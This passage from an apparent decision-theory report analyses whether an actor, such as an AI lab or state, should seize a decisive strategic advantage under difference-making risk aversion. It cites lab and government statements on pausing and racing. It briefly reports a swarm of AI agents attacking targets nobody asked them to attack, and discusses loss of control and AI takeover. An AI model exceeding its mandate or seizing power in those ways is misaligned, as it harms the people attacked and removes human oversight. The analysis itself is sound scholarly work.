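All of this depends on the actor being unsure what the default is worth. If the default has the same value in every state of nature, ranking options by the difference they make is the same as ranking them by the value of the world, as noted earlier. That ranking respects stochastic dominance, because raising the chance of reaching any level of value can only raise the rank-weighted score.

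In the coin case, suppose that doing nothing leaves the world at 5 on either face, instead of 10 on one and 0 on the other. The average value of doing nothing is still 5. A now makes a difference of 15 or 5, which scores 7.5, and B makes a difference of 5 or 15 + x, which scores 7.5 + x/4. The actor prefers B for every positive x.

The same thing happens in the choice to seize. If the actor is certain that its rivals would ruin the future, the default is worth 0, seizing scores (100 + x)/4, and the actor seizes. If it is certain that the default is worth 100, it abstains unless x exceeds 300. That threshold is high, but abstaining below it doesn't violate dominance, because seizing puts a guaranteed good future at risk and so no longer dominates abstaining. Only an actor who is unsure whether the future would go well without it can choose a dominated option.

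### Replacing a future and adding to one

Mustafa, the donor who split his gift between bednets and deworming, was also unsure how good the world would be if he gave nothing. The rule is less likely to recommend a stochastically dominated option in his case, because his gift adds some good to the world and leaves nearly everything else as it was. If the world is worth W without his gift and the gift does D worth of good, the world is worth W + D with it. Subtracting W leaves D, however uncertain he is about W.

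With a decisive strategic advantage, the holder's choices would settle much of what its rivals' choices would otherwise have settled. The future would have value V instead of W, so seizing the advantage makes a difference of V − W. Here, subtracting the default's value W adds uncertainty. In the independent case with x = 0, the value of the seized future ranges from 0 to 100, but the difference made by seizing ranges from −100 to +100. The actor dislikes both the uncertainty in the future it seizes and the uncertainty in the future it gives up.

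Replacement also means the harm occurs when the default is good, as in the earlier comparison of the three rules. WIT explains the coin case similarly. B adds value on tails, where the background is worse, and it adds more than enough to make up for the bad background. Total value under B is therefore never below 10, but an actor who subtracts the background no longer sees this.

Few seizures would replace everything. Suppose that with probability q the identity of whoever holds power decides independently how the future goes, and that otherwise the two futures share the same fate. Then c = 1/2 − q/4, and the threshold is

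x = 200q − 50q².

Full replacement (q = 1) gives 150 as before. If q is only 0.1, the threshold is still 19.5, so the actor would abstain even if seizing offered an even chance of 119 instead of 100.

Compare this with a donor who faces the same uncertain world, worth 100 or 0, and can either add 4 for certain or take a 50% chance of adding 10. Whether the gamble pays off is independent of how good the world is. The certain gift scores 4 and the gamble 2.5, so the donor chooses the certain gift, even though it adds one unit less on average. But the gamble leaves a one-quarter chance that the world ends up worth 0, while the certain gift guarantees that it is worth at least 4. The gamble therefore does not stochastically dominate the certain gift, so the donor's choice does not violate stochastic dominance.

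WIT offers the general safeguard that an action cannot stochastically dominate another whose worst payoff is better, provided the background is independent of what the actions add. It concludes that two choices are probably not stochastically dominated: diversifying, and giving to malaria charities rather than existential-risk projects.

The safeguard works in the example because the background cannot fall below 0, but it can fail when the background has no lower bound. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows that a strong enough independent background risk can make a gamble with a higher average stochastically dominate one with a lower average.

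For example, an actor who is risk averse about the difference it makes declines an even chance of losing 10 or gaining 20, because the gamble's score is −10 + 30/4 = −2.5, below the 0 for declining. Suppose the background value is independent of the gamble and follows a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and tails that shrink by the same proportion with each further unit. If its standard deviation is above about 29.4, accepting the gamble stochastically dominates declining it, even though the worst payoff is −10 from accepting and 0 from declining. With a background this spread out, the possible gain of 20 reduces the chance of a total below any given level by more than the possible loss of 10 increases it.

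The shape of the tails matters as well as the spread. With a normal distribution (the bell curve), no standard deviation would be large enough. Its tails shrink faster and faster, so for low enough totals, the possible loss always raises the chance of a worse total by more than the possible gain reduces it.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) that background uncertainty can make ordinary options with higher averages stochastically dominant, while often leaving people free to decline "Pascalian" gambles, which offer a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Some forms of this uncertainty would make Mustafa's decision to split stochastically dominated too, because giving everything to bednets does slightly more good on average. Evie's choice of health over extinction prevention is probably less likely to be dominated.

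The rule can therefore recommend a stochastically dominated option to donors too, but only if their uncertainty about the rest of the world takes a particular form. For an actor deciding whether to seize control, this can happen even when the default outcome is simply good or bad. The actor also stands to lose much more, because the forgone improvement can be comparable in size to the whole value of a good future.

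### Parallels in economics

Economists have found the same conflict in choices about money. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) considers people who turn down small favourable bets while their health and investments already expose them to much larger risks. It shows that, under plausible levels of background risk, no theory of choice can describe people as avoiding risk in small gambles, respecting stochastic dominance and taking that background risk into account all at once. The result covers expected utility theory, rank-dependent utility and prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point.

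Difference-making risk aversion fits this pattern. The actor stays cautious about small gambles by ignoring the parts of the outcome that its choice doesn't affect. As a result, it respects stochastic dominance among the differences it makes, but not always among total outcomes.

Economists use the term "narrow bracketing" for judging one risk apart from others. Suppose someone must make two choices. The first is between a certain gain of 45 and an even chance of gaining 100. The second is between a certain loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100. Many people are cautious about gains and take risks to avoid losses, so they would choose the certain gain and the risky loss. Together these give an even chance of +45 or −55. The two rejected options would have given an even chance of +50 or −50, so both the good and the bad outcome would have been 5 higher.

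*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) cites Rabin and Weizsäcker's 2009 finding that people frequently violate stochastic dominance in a way that fits narrow bracketing. It also proves that, within its framework, dominance rules out every form of bracketing except putting all the risks together. The bettor with two choices evaluates both, but an actor who is risk averse about the difference it makes evaluates only the risk attached to its action and leaves out the risk in the default.

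Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in the early 1980s, is closer still in structure because it also compares outcomes within each state of nature. It compares the chosen option with the rejected one instead of with a default. Suppose three states are equally likely, and one option gives 10, 20 and 30 while another gives 21, 31 and 11. The second stochastically dominates the first because its outcomes, sorted from lowest to highest, are 11, 21 and 31, each 1 higher than the first option's. But the second falls short by 19 in the third state, while the first falls short by 11 in each of the other two. If regret grows with the square of the shortfall, choosing the second option produces more regret, 361 against 242, so a regret-averse person chooses the first.

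In the coin case, the same person would choose B for every positive x. A beats B by 10 on heads and B beats A by 10 + x on tails, so A always carries more regret. The default plays no part in that comparison. Without a default, however, preferences can become cyclic. If three options give 10, 20 and 30 in rotated orders across the three states, squared regret makes the first preferable to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Greaves and colleagues note that difference-making risk aversion would also produce cycles if the actor measured each option against its rival. A fixed default prevents cycles by giving every option a single score, but the actor then has to know which option is the default.

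## What counts as doing nothing when rivals are also building?

This report has so far treated abstaining as the default and as a single option. In a race, an actor could "do nothing" in several ways, and who ends up with power depends on which one it chooses.

The actor could stop work, but this leaves the balance of power unchanged only if its rivals stop too. In Bostrom's example, the follower is six months behind. If the leader stopped for good and the follower carried on, the follower would reach the fast stage first and would then have the choice of whether to seize the advantage.

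Doing nothing could mean continuing the actor's present plan. A laboratory with a training run under way, for example, needs no new decision to let it finish. Who ends up with power then depends on the plan. If the plan would already give the actor a dominant lead, continuing it is the same as seizing that lead.

Keeping pace means staying level with rivals without trying to dominate them. Power stays divided while parity lasts, but the actor has to keep working to maintain parity, and in Bostrom's example a six-month gap is enough to end it.

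Finally, the actor could hand control to a joint project, as the American government offered to do in the Baruch plan. This requires the others to agree, and Stalin did not, so an actor that takes a joint project as its default also has to say what happens if the others refuse. This option sounds least like doing nothing, though a state that had already signed a treaty to create a joint project would be carrying out its present plan.

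### How the default can decide the answer

In the earlier case, the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0 if the actor abstains and, independently, equally likely to be worth 100 + x or 0 if it seizes the advantage. With abstaining as the default, seizing scores −37.5 + x/4, so the actor abstains until x reaches 150.

Now let seizing be the default. Abstaining makes a difference of −x if both futures would be good, +100 if only the future after abstaining would be good, −(100 + x) if only the seized future would be good, and 0 if neither would. For positive x, its score is

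−(100 + x) + 100 × (3/4)² + x × (1/2)² + 100 × (1/4)² = −37.5 − 3x/4.

This is always negative, so the actor seizes. For any x between 0 and 150, the rule therefore selects whichever option the actor calls the default, even though the options, outcomes and probabilities are the same in both calculations.

This happens because the score is the average of the lower of two independent draws. The lower of two numbers is their midpoint minus half the gap between them, so the score is the average difference minus half the average gap. Swapping the default and its rival reverses the sign of every difference, and therefore of the average, but leaves the gaps the same size. Here the average difference is x/2 in one direction and −x/2 in the other, while the deduction, half the average gap, is 37.5 + x/4 in both. An option beats the default only if its average advantage is larger than the deduction,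 so when neither option's is, whichever one is the default wins.

When seizing is the default, the rule can also recommend seizing when it is plainly worse than abstaining. If a good future under the actor would be worth less than 100, the actor still seizes as long as that value is above 40. At 41, it chooses an even chance of 41 or nothing over an even chance of 100 or nothing. So the earlier claim that the rule never leads an actor to seize when abstaining stochastically dominates seizing holds only when abstaining is the default.

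The same can happen with more options. Suppose the actor has one rival, and each is as likely to govern well as badly, independently of the other.

- Stopping gives the rival control, and the world is worth 100 or 0.
- Seizing makes it worth 120 or 0.
- Keeping pace makes it worth 100 if both would govern well, 50 if only one would and 0 if neither would.
- A joint project makes it worth 50 for certain.

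Each row of the table takes a different option as the default and gives the score of all four.

| Default | Stop | Keep pace | Joint project | Seize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −18.75 | −25 | −32.5 |
| Keep pace | −18.75 | 0 | −18.75 | −13.75 |
| Joint project | −25 | −18.75 | 0 | −20 |
| Seize (as the present plan) | −52.5 | −33.75 | −40 | 0 |

If an actor is risk averse about the difference it makes, whichever option counts as doing nothing beats all the alternatives. An actor that maximises expected value would seize, since seizing averages 60 and every other option averages 50. An actor that is risk averse about overall value would choose the joint project, which scores 50, compared with 31.25 for keeping pace, 30 for seizing and 25 for stopping. Neither of these last two choices depends on which option counts as doing nothing.

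Psychologists have found that changing the baseline can also reverse people's choices, though by a different mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent of participants took the certain option. When the same results were described as deaths, 78 per cent took the gamble. Participants were cautious about gains but took risks to avoid losses. An actor using the rank-weighted score would make the same choice under both descriptions, because changing the baseline from "everyone dies" to "nobody dies" only subtracts a constant, but its choice can reverse when the default is itself uncertain.

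### If abstaining hands control to a bad ruler

In the choice between two options, with abstaining as the default, the actor seizes if it is certain that abstaining would hand control to a rival whose rule is worth 0. Abstaining is still the default in this case, but the forecast of what would follow from it has changed.

Most actors would be less certain than that. Let x be 0, so that seizing offers an even chance of 100, and let g be the chance that the future would be good if the actor abstained. If the two futures are independent, seizing scores

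25 − 150g + 50g²,

which is positive when g is below about 18 per cent. An actor that went by averages would seize whenever g was below 50 per cent. Difference-making risk aversion therefore still demands a very low opinion of the rivals, but an actor that holds such an opinion gets permission to seize, which makes it important how laboratories and governments describe their rivals.

With better evidence about the rivals, the actor could estimate g more accurately, but it would still have to decide whether to measure the difference it makes against stopping, its present plan or something else.

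A bad rival is also a stronger argument against stopping than for seizing. If the rival in the four-option example were certain to govern badly and stopping were the baseline, seizing would score 30, keeping pace 12.5, and a joint project still worth 50 would score 50. The rule would then favour seizing over stopping, but it would favour the joint project over both if one were really on offer.

### Objections to giving one option special status

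The first objection is that the rule gives doing nothing a special status. If only consequences matter morally, it should make no difference whether we describe an option with given consequences as acting or as refraining. Measuring from the status quo or the present plan doesn't help, because that gives the special status to a different option. To a consequentialist, giving any option this status looks like a concern with avoiding personal responsibility for harm.

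A consequentialist might still adopt the rule as a habit. People confident that they are acting for the greater good may underrate the value of cooperating and following social norms, and a bias towards leaving things alone could correct for that. But this practical argument gives the default no moral weight of its own, and another habit might prevent the same mistakes without recommending dominated options.

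The second objection concerns unforeseeable side effects. Small actions can change the weather weeks later, so suppose an act would shift a tornado from one of two equally likely states of nature to the other. The world is worth 0 with the tornado and 1 without it.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 (tornado) | 1 (no tornado) |
| Act | 1 (no tornado) | 0 (tornado) |

The act doesn't make a tornado more likely, but it makes a difference of +1 in one state and −1 in the other. That scores −0.5, so the actor sticks with the default. If the act also did some good for certain, the actor would still decline it unless that good was worth at least half the harm of a tornado.

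An actor that maximises expected value can ignore side effects like these if they are as likely to be good as bad, because they cancel in the average. The rank-weighted score counts the harms more heavily than the benefits, so the same side effects lower it. If an act's side effects, measured from the default, follow a bell curve centred on zero, they lower the score by about 0.56 times their standard deviation. An act that does 10 units of good for certain would fail the test if that standard deviation were above about 18. The far-future consequences of almost any act could easily vary by more than the good it was meant to do.

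This would count against an AI laboratory publishing a safety method or proposing a treaty, as well as against it seizing power. If the present plan is the default, this would also count against abandoning that plan. A defender could ignore effects too remote to foresee, but would then need a principled cutoff, and many of the effects that make a decisive advantage worrying are also remote.

The third objection is that the rule favors whatever plan is already in place. A donor with standing monthly payments has to act to redirect them, and if the payments are the default, any alternative has to be better by enough to offset the deduction for spread. A donor who had started with the alternative would be equally reluctant to switch the other way. The rule can make an old decision, perhaps a careless one, a reason to carry on.

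It also applies to other people's plans. Suppose a rival is about to make a bet that will leave the world worth 100 or 0 with equal chances, and the actor could persuade it to stop, which would leave the world worth 60 for certain. The actor's default is to say nothing. Persuading the rival would then make the world 60 better if the bet would have failed and 40 worse if it would have succeeded, and the score is

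−40 + 100 × (1/2)² = −15.

So the actor says nothing, although persuading the rival would raise the average from 50 to 60 and remove all uncertainty about how good the world will be. If the rival's bet would have turned out well, persuading the rival would cause a loss, and the actor would be responsible for it. An actor that was risk averse about overall value would speak up, since doing so would raise the world's score from 25 to 60.

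The rival might follow the same rule as the actor, with not betting as its default. Its bet would then make a difference of +40 or −60, which scores −35, so it should not bet. Yet under the same rule, the actor should not persuade the rival to stop. Both results hold whenever the safe outcome is worth between 25 and 75. An actor who cites difference-making risk aversion as a reason for its own restraint may therefore be unable to cite it as a reason to ask others for restraint.

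### Can the difference between doing and allowing harm supply a default?

Greaves and colleagues grant a default only for the sake of argument, so none of these objections hurts their case against the rule. The rule's defenders, however, need a default that matters morally.

One could choose the default by appealing to the common view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Standard examples are holding someone's head under water, which does harm, and failing to throw a life preserver, which allows it. If the distinction matters morally, an option on which the actor only allows harm might be a good candidate for the default. Philosophers have worked out the distinction in enough detail to test it on an actor that is already in the lead.

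Seizing a decisive advantage counts as doing rather than allowing, even when rivals are also building. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example by Frances Howard-Snyder in which an SS officer, Franz, tortures someone to death. Had Franz stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the victim. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that seized power and used it badly could not claim that it merely allowed the harm because a competitor would have done the same.

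Continuing the present plan is also a poor candidate for doing nothing if the plan leads to domination. Philippa Foot counted both starting a harmful sequence and keeping one going as doing harm. Warren Quinn described a passenger on a train heading for a person tied to the tracks. The passenger could stop the train but lets it run because it is taking him where he wants to go. Quinn thought that this passenger kills, even though he doesn't move. A laboratory that lets a training run finish because it wants the resulting lead is in a similar position.

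Stopping is harder to classify because the leader's continued work may maintain a barrier, its lead, that keeps a worse actor from dominating. Jeff McMahan holds that withdrawing a barrier counts as merely allowing harm only if the agent provided the barrier and it either needs the agent's continued support or is not yet in operation. A technological lead usually needs continued work, so on his view stopping would allow harm, whereas dismantling a safeguard that already worked without the leader's help would count as doing harm. Some other philosophers classify every removal of a barrier as doing harm, some classify every one as allowing harm, and some put such cases in a third category.

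The leader's past actions also matter. The philosopher Jason Hanna discusses a case in which someone who poisoned a teapot in the morning can still warn the victim in the afternoon. Failing to warn seems worse than ordinary letting die, though it is not a second act of killing. Similarly, if the leader's earlier research brought its rivals close to superintelligence, walking away and letting them use it would not be a clear case of merely allowing harm.

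So the distinction counts against treating seizing as the default, or a present plan that amounts to seizing. It doesn't determine whether the default is stopping, keeping pace or joining a common project. In the four-option example this doesn't affect the main question, because seizing scores below zero against all three. But if the rival were certain to govern badly, seizing would score 30 measured from stopping and −20 measured from a joint project worth 50, so the actor would again need to know which of the permissible options was the default.

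According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm proposes that the right baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except in cases of overdetermination, where more than one cause would be enough to bring about the result. A race in which several projects could each achieve dominance may be such a case. Camilla Colombo objects that Kamm's baseline already presupposes a particular account of doing and allowing. She thinks the distinction between doing and allowing is a useful guide in standard cases but a less reliable one when cases are unusual or underdescribed. The choice to seize a decisive advantage is both unusual and underdescribed.

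Relying on the distinction would not remove the problem of side effects. In *The Paralysis Argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue that constraints on doing harm, combined with the unforeseeable long-run effects of everyday actions, imply that we should try to do as little as possible, a conclusion they regard as absurd. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the behaviour increases someone's risk of harm, judged in advance. Her reply would permit the act in the tornado example if it left each person's risk unchanged. A defender of difference-making risk aversion can't simply adopt this reply, because difference-making risk aversion penalises the act even when nobody's risk goes up.

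The mismatch between the distinction and the rule goes deeper. Franz made no difference to whether his victim died, since Hans would have stepped in, yet he did something terrible. Likewise, if both the leader and its rival would ruin the future, the leader makes a difference of zero under the rule when it seizes power and ruins the future. On the usual understanding of doing harm, the leader would still be responsible for the ruin. The distinction most directly supports a constraint against harming people. It gives no reason to subtract the value of a default from every outcome, or to be averse to spread in the resulting differences.

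Bernard Williams's story of Jim shows how such a constraint can conflict with benevolence. Jim can save a group of captives from execution by shooting one of them himself. Most philosophers think he should shoot, but non-consequentialists generally hold that he also has very strong moral reasons not to. Greaves and colleagues see less room for a similar defence of difference-making preferences, because the people who have them often mean to express benevolence. A laboratory that refuses to seize power because it must not harm people can keep refusing even if it thinks its rivals would govern badly, whereas one that refuses only because of the difference-making rule would have to reconsider as its opinion of its rivals got worse.

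## What do labs and states say about the difference their choice would make?

AI companies and governments have said much about what would happen if they held back. The statements discussed here concern related choices, such as whether to pause, how fast to build and who should be ahead. In them, nobody expresses an aversion to spread in the difference they would make or announces a plan to dominate the world. An argument can still fit one decision rule better than another, because applying the rules requires different facts. Expected value and overall-value risk aversion require only the chances of good and bad futures under each option. An actor that is risk averse about its own difference also has to know how often its choice would ruin a future that would otherwise have gone well.

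### Leaving the field to someone worse

Until February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to bring the risks of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, even if that meant pausing. The new version of its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops this promise and describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. It still recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but commits to them only where it can be confident the other relevant developers are following them.

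Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, points out that earlier versions had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The August 2026 version of the policy kept the passage about pausing unilaterally.

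The old promise limited the risk that Anthropic itself created, much like a constraint against doing harm. The new argument is about the total risk to the world, whoever creates it, so it fits expected value or overall-value risk aversion. An actor that was risk averse about the difference it makes would find the argument incomplete.

Suppose the world is worth 0 after a catastrophe and 100 otherwise, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careful lab pauses and 15 per cent if it continues. The average favours continuing, by 85 to 80, and so does the overall-value score, by 72.25 to 64. But the lab's own models might cause a catastrophe that pausing would have avoided. Call the probability of that b. The probability that continuing prevents a catastrophe must then be b + 0.05, and with pausing as the default, continuing scores

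−100 + 100(1 − b)² + 100(b + 0.05)².

This is positive only if b is below about 0.13 per cent, or one chance in 760. If catastrophe under one choice were independent of catastrophe under the other, b would be 12 per cent and the score −19.7. So a lab following the difference-making rule would pause unless it was almost certain that it would never be the one to cause an otherwise avoidable disaster. (If continuing were the default, the same lab would continue.)

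Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader version of the argument in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the idea of stopping the technology is "fundamentally untenable" because if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. On this view, a single company that abstains delays powerful AI very little. Its choice mainly affects who leads and how carefully they build, so the argument is only as strong as the case that the replacement would be worse.

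In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also names a default, writing that the idea behind Anthropic was to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with what it would be "if we didn't exist". It would do this through a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. For example, he asks recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He admits that the strategy works better if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

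Amodei says that the total risk is lower with Anthropic than without it. This is a claim about the difference one company makes, but it doesn't express risk aversion about that difference, because he doesn't say that Anthropic should give up some of the expected benefit to reduce the chance of making things worse. An actor that cares only about the average outcome could make the same claim.

His estimate of the difference is open to dispute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing to superintelligence Anthropic induces others to race as well. If Mowshowitz is right, rivals would move more slowly without Anthropic, and any estimate of the difference Anthropic makes should account for that.

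Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers build and govern it, so he rejects the idea that developing it is a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds. All three rules can accommodate this, since the probabilities may differ between options. But when a lab estimates its chance of success, it is partly estimating its own competence, which it has obvious reasons to overrate.

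### Who should lead?

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote this recommendation in *The Manhattan Trap* but note that it had not yet influenced policy much. The dominant American view at the time was that the US should keep a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

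President Trump rejected Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. Amodei nonetheless credits the White House with an incident hotline to China and an accord that encourages companies to admit outside evaluators.

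Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" doesn't fit any of the three rules, because they all rank options by how good the world would be, and the remark is about who wins. A government could want to win for its own sake, and could be risk averse about its own power, as the government in the earlier example was about territory. The remark supports a conclusion about the good of the world only if one adds that the world would be better if America won.

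In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists the actors he fears might misuse AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies, including by implication his own. He thinks preventing a global totalitarian dictatorship should be among humanity's highest priorities. He writes that a coalition of democracies that achieved "predominance in powerful AI" could defend itself against autocracies, contain them and limit their abuses. But he thinks democracies should not use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and that no small group of people should be able to operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

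The reasoning for a coalition's predominance is similar to the reasoning for insurance discussed earlier, in which the actor gains power to prevent the worst future, though predominance is not quite a decisive strategic advantage. Amodei's tone sometimes suggests risk aversion about overall value. He concedes that nuclear weapons might still deter a country armed with powerful AI, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. Someone who maximised expected value and thought a permanent dictatorship bad enough would say the same, so we can't tell from this remark which rule he follows. An actor that was risk averse about its own difference would also have to ask how often the coalition would turn tyrannical in a world that would have stayed free without it. Amodei accepts that democratic governments might turn these tools on their own people, but he doesn't say how likely that is.

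Predominance would also leave some dangers in place. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* says that a biological weapon or a failure of control would harm members and non-members alike, and that a closed group of states would struggle to achieve legitimacy or verify compliance.

### Arguments for slowing down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories wrote that a dramatically better future was possible but not guaranteed, and that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. They wanted governments to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the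 frontier". In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project takes this to mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a country or internationally. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down without committing anyone to use it, so people who follow any of the three rules could sign the letter.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the access an employee would have,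 that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that any slowdown must not let China overtake America and its allies, according to *The Indian Express*' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He did not propose that anyone give up a lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the proposal and promised evaluators the same access, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, *The Indian Express* reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Musk's version, a lab could still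 gain a decisive strategic advantage. It would keep its most capable systems to itself, and outsiders would find it harder to see how far ahead it was.

A slowdown that everyone joins is more like Mustafa's gift to charity than like a seizure of power, because it could make the future safer without changing who controls it. But an actor that is risk averse about its own difference might still oppose it, if racing is the default. Suppose a slowdown has a 5 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would have cost 100, and no chance of doing harm. Its score is 100 × 0.05² = 0.25, so the actor supports it. Now add a 1 per cent chance that the slowdown lets a much worse rival overtake, which also costs 100. The average improvement is still 4, but the score becomes

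−100 + 100 × 0.99² + 100 × 0.05² = −1.74,

and the actor keeps racing.

At the end of November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as experiments and argued that self-regulation was not enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

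Critics thought the measures far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) complains that Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

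Häggström's comparison has only one car, and if that were the real situation, the driver should stop under all three rules, provided the canyon was close enough. Amodei objects to stopping partly because there are other cars. A law like the one Casar and Sanders want would stop every developer it covered, so his objection would be much weaker for those developers, though a foreign rival could still carry on.

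Amodei's two further reasons for not stopping are that AI has great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it. If he would, his case for continuing depends mainly on what others would do if Anthropic stopped, rather than on his opinion of the technology.

### The Manhattan Trap

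*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that an American race to superintelligence is extremely dangerous if two assumptions made by its supporters are both true. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it produced a sudden leap in military power and undermined nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or interfere before it was too late. These conditions are demanding, and they also make racing dangerous.

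- **War.** A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. The racing state can avoid this risk only if its adversaries don't understand what is at stake, if it can keep a huge project secret, or if its adversaries think they can win, in which case its own victory is far from assured.
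- **Loss of control.** A system powerful enough to defeat the armed forces of a superpower would threaten its own developers if they lost control of it. The sudden leap in capability that would make the advantage decisive is also where the risk of losing control is theoretically highest, and competition leaves less time to prepare.
- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the system would have unprecedented power at home as well as abroad. An American project to defend liberal democracy might therefore end it, especially if the government built the system quickly and in secret.

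A state has to get past all three dangers to win. With equal gains and losses, the overall chance of success needed, as worked out earlier, is 50 per cent for an actor that goes by averages and 71 per cent for one that is risk averse about the difference it makes. If the three dangers are equally hard to get past and independent of one another, the first actor needs a 79 per cent chance of getting past each one, and the second needs 89 per cent. At 85 per cent each, the overall chance of success is 61 per cent, so the first actor would try to seize the advantage and the second would not.

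Katzke and Futerman don't rely on either kind of risk aversion, because racing is a mistake even in expected value if the dangers are large enough. They don't estimate how large the dangers are, and they explicitly take no position on loss of control. They conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They recommend an agreement with mechanisms to verify that nobody is building superintelligence.

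The argument supports restraint by everyone more strongly than restraint by one state. If America abstained and China raced, China's project would face the same three barriers, and much of the harm would fall on the world if it failed. The world would then face these dangers whether or not America tried to seize the advantage itself.

### How well would the winners rule?

Even an actor that got past the first two barriers would have to use its power well, and people who write about AI risk disagree about how likely that is. Optimists argue that most people behave well when they are safe, and that past rulers were cruel largely because of greed, fear of rivals and bad information. They think a ruler with secure power and an obedient superintelligence would have little to fear, could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and could easily get honest advice. On this view, concentrated control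 could be safer than a world in which many rivals each had an AI system that could invent new weapons. One advocate guesses that if the people most likely to gain control did so, the risk of a very bad outcome would be 1 to 10 per cent, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

Pessimists reply that people vary enormously in how kind they are, and that those willing to take over the world are more likely to be narcissistic or ruthless. They might also be vengeful or sadistic, or make mistakes that a superintelligence would not. Some therefore think a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover, since today's AI systems are more patient and honest than most people. But an AI system that seized power would be one whose training had failed badly, and its values might be so alien that it created nothing worthwhile. Sceptics add that trained systems often end up with goals their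 developers did not intend.

All of these are judgements based on psychology, history and the behaviour of current AI systems. Nobody has ever held this kind of power, so there are no cases to measure.

The range of 1 to 10 per cent is also too wide to settle what an actor following the difference-making rule should do. Suppose the default future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0. Seizing leads to a future worth −100 with probability t and 100 otherwise, independently of how the default would have turned out. The difference then ranges from −200 to +100, and its score is

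25 − 350t + 150t².

| Chance of a very bad ruler (t) | Average difference | Score of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +48 | 21.5 |
| 5% | +40 | 7.9 |
| 10% | +30 | −8.5 |

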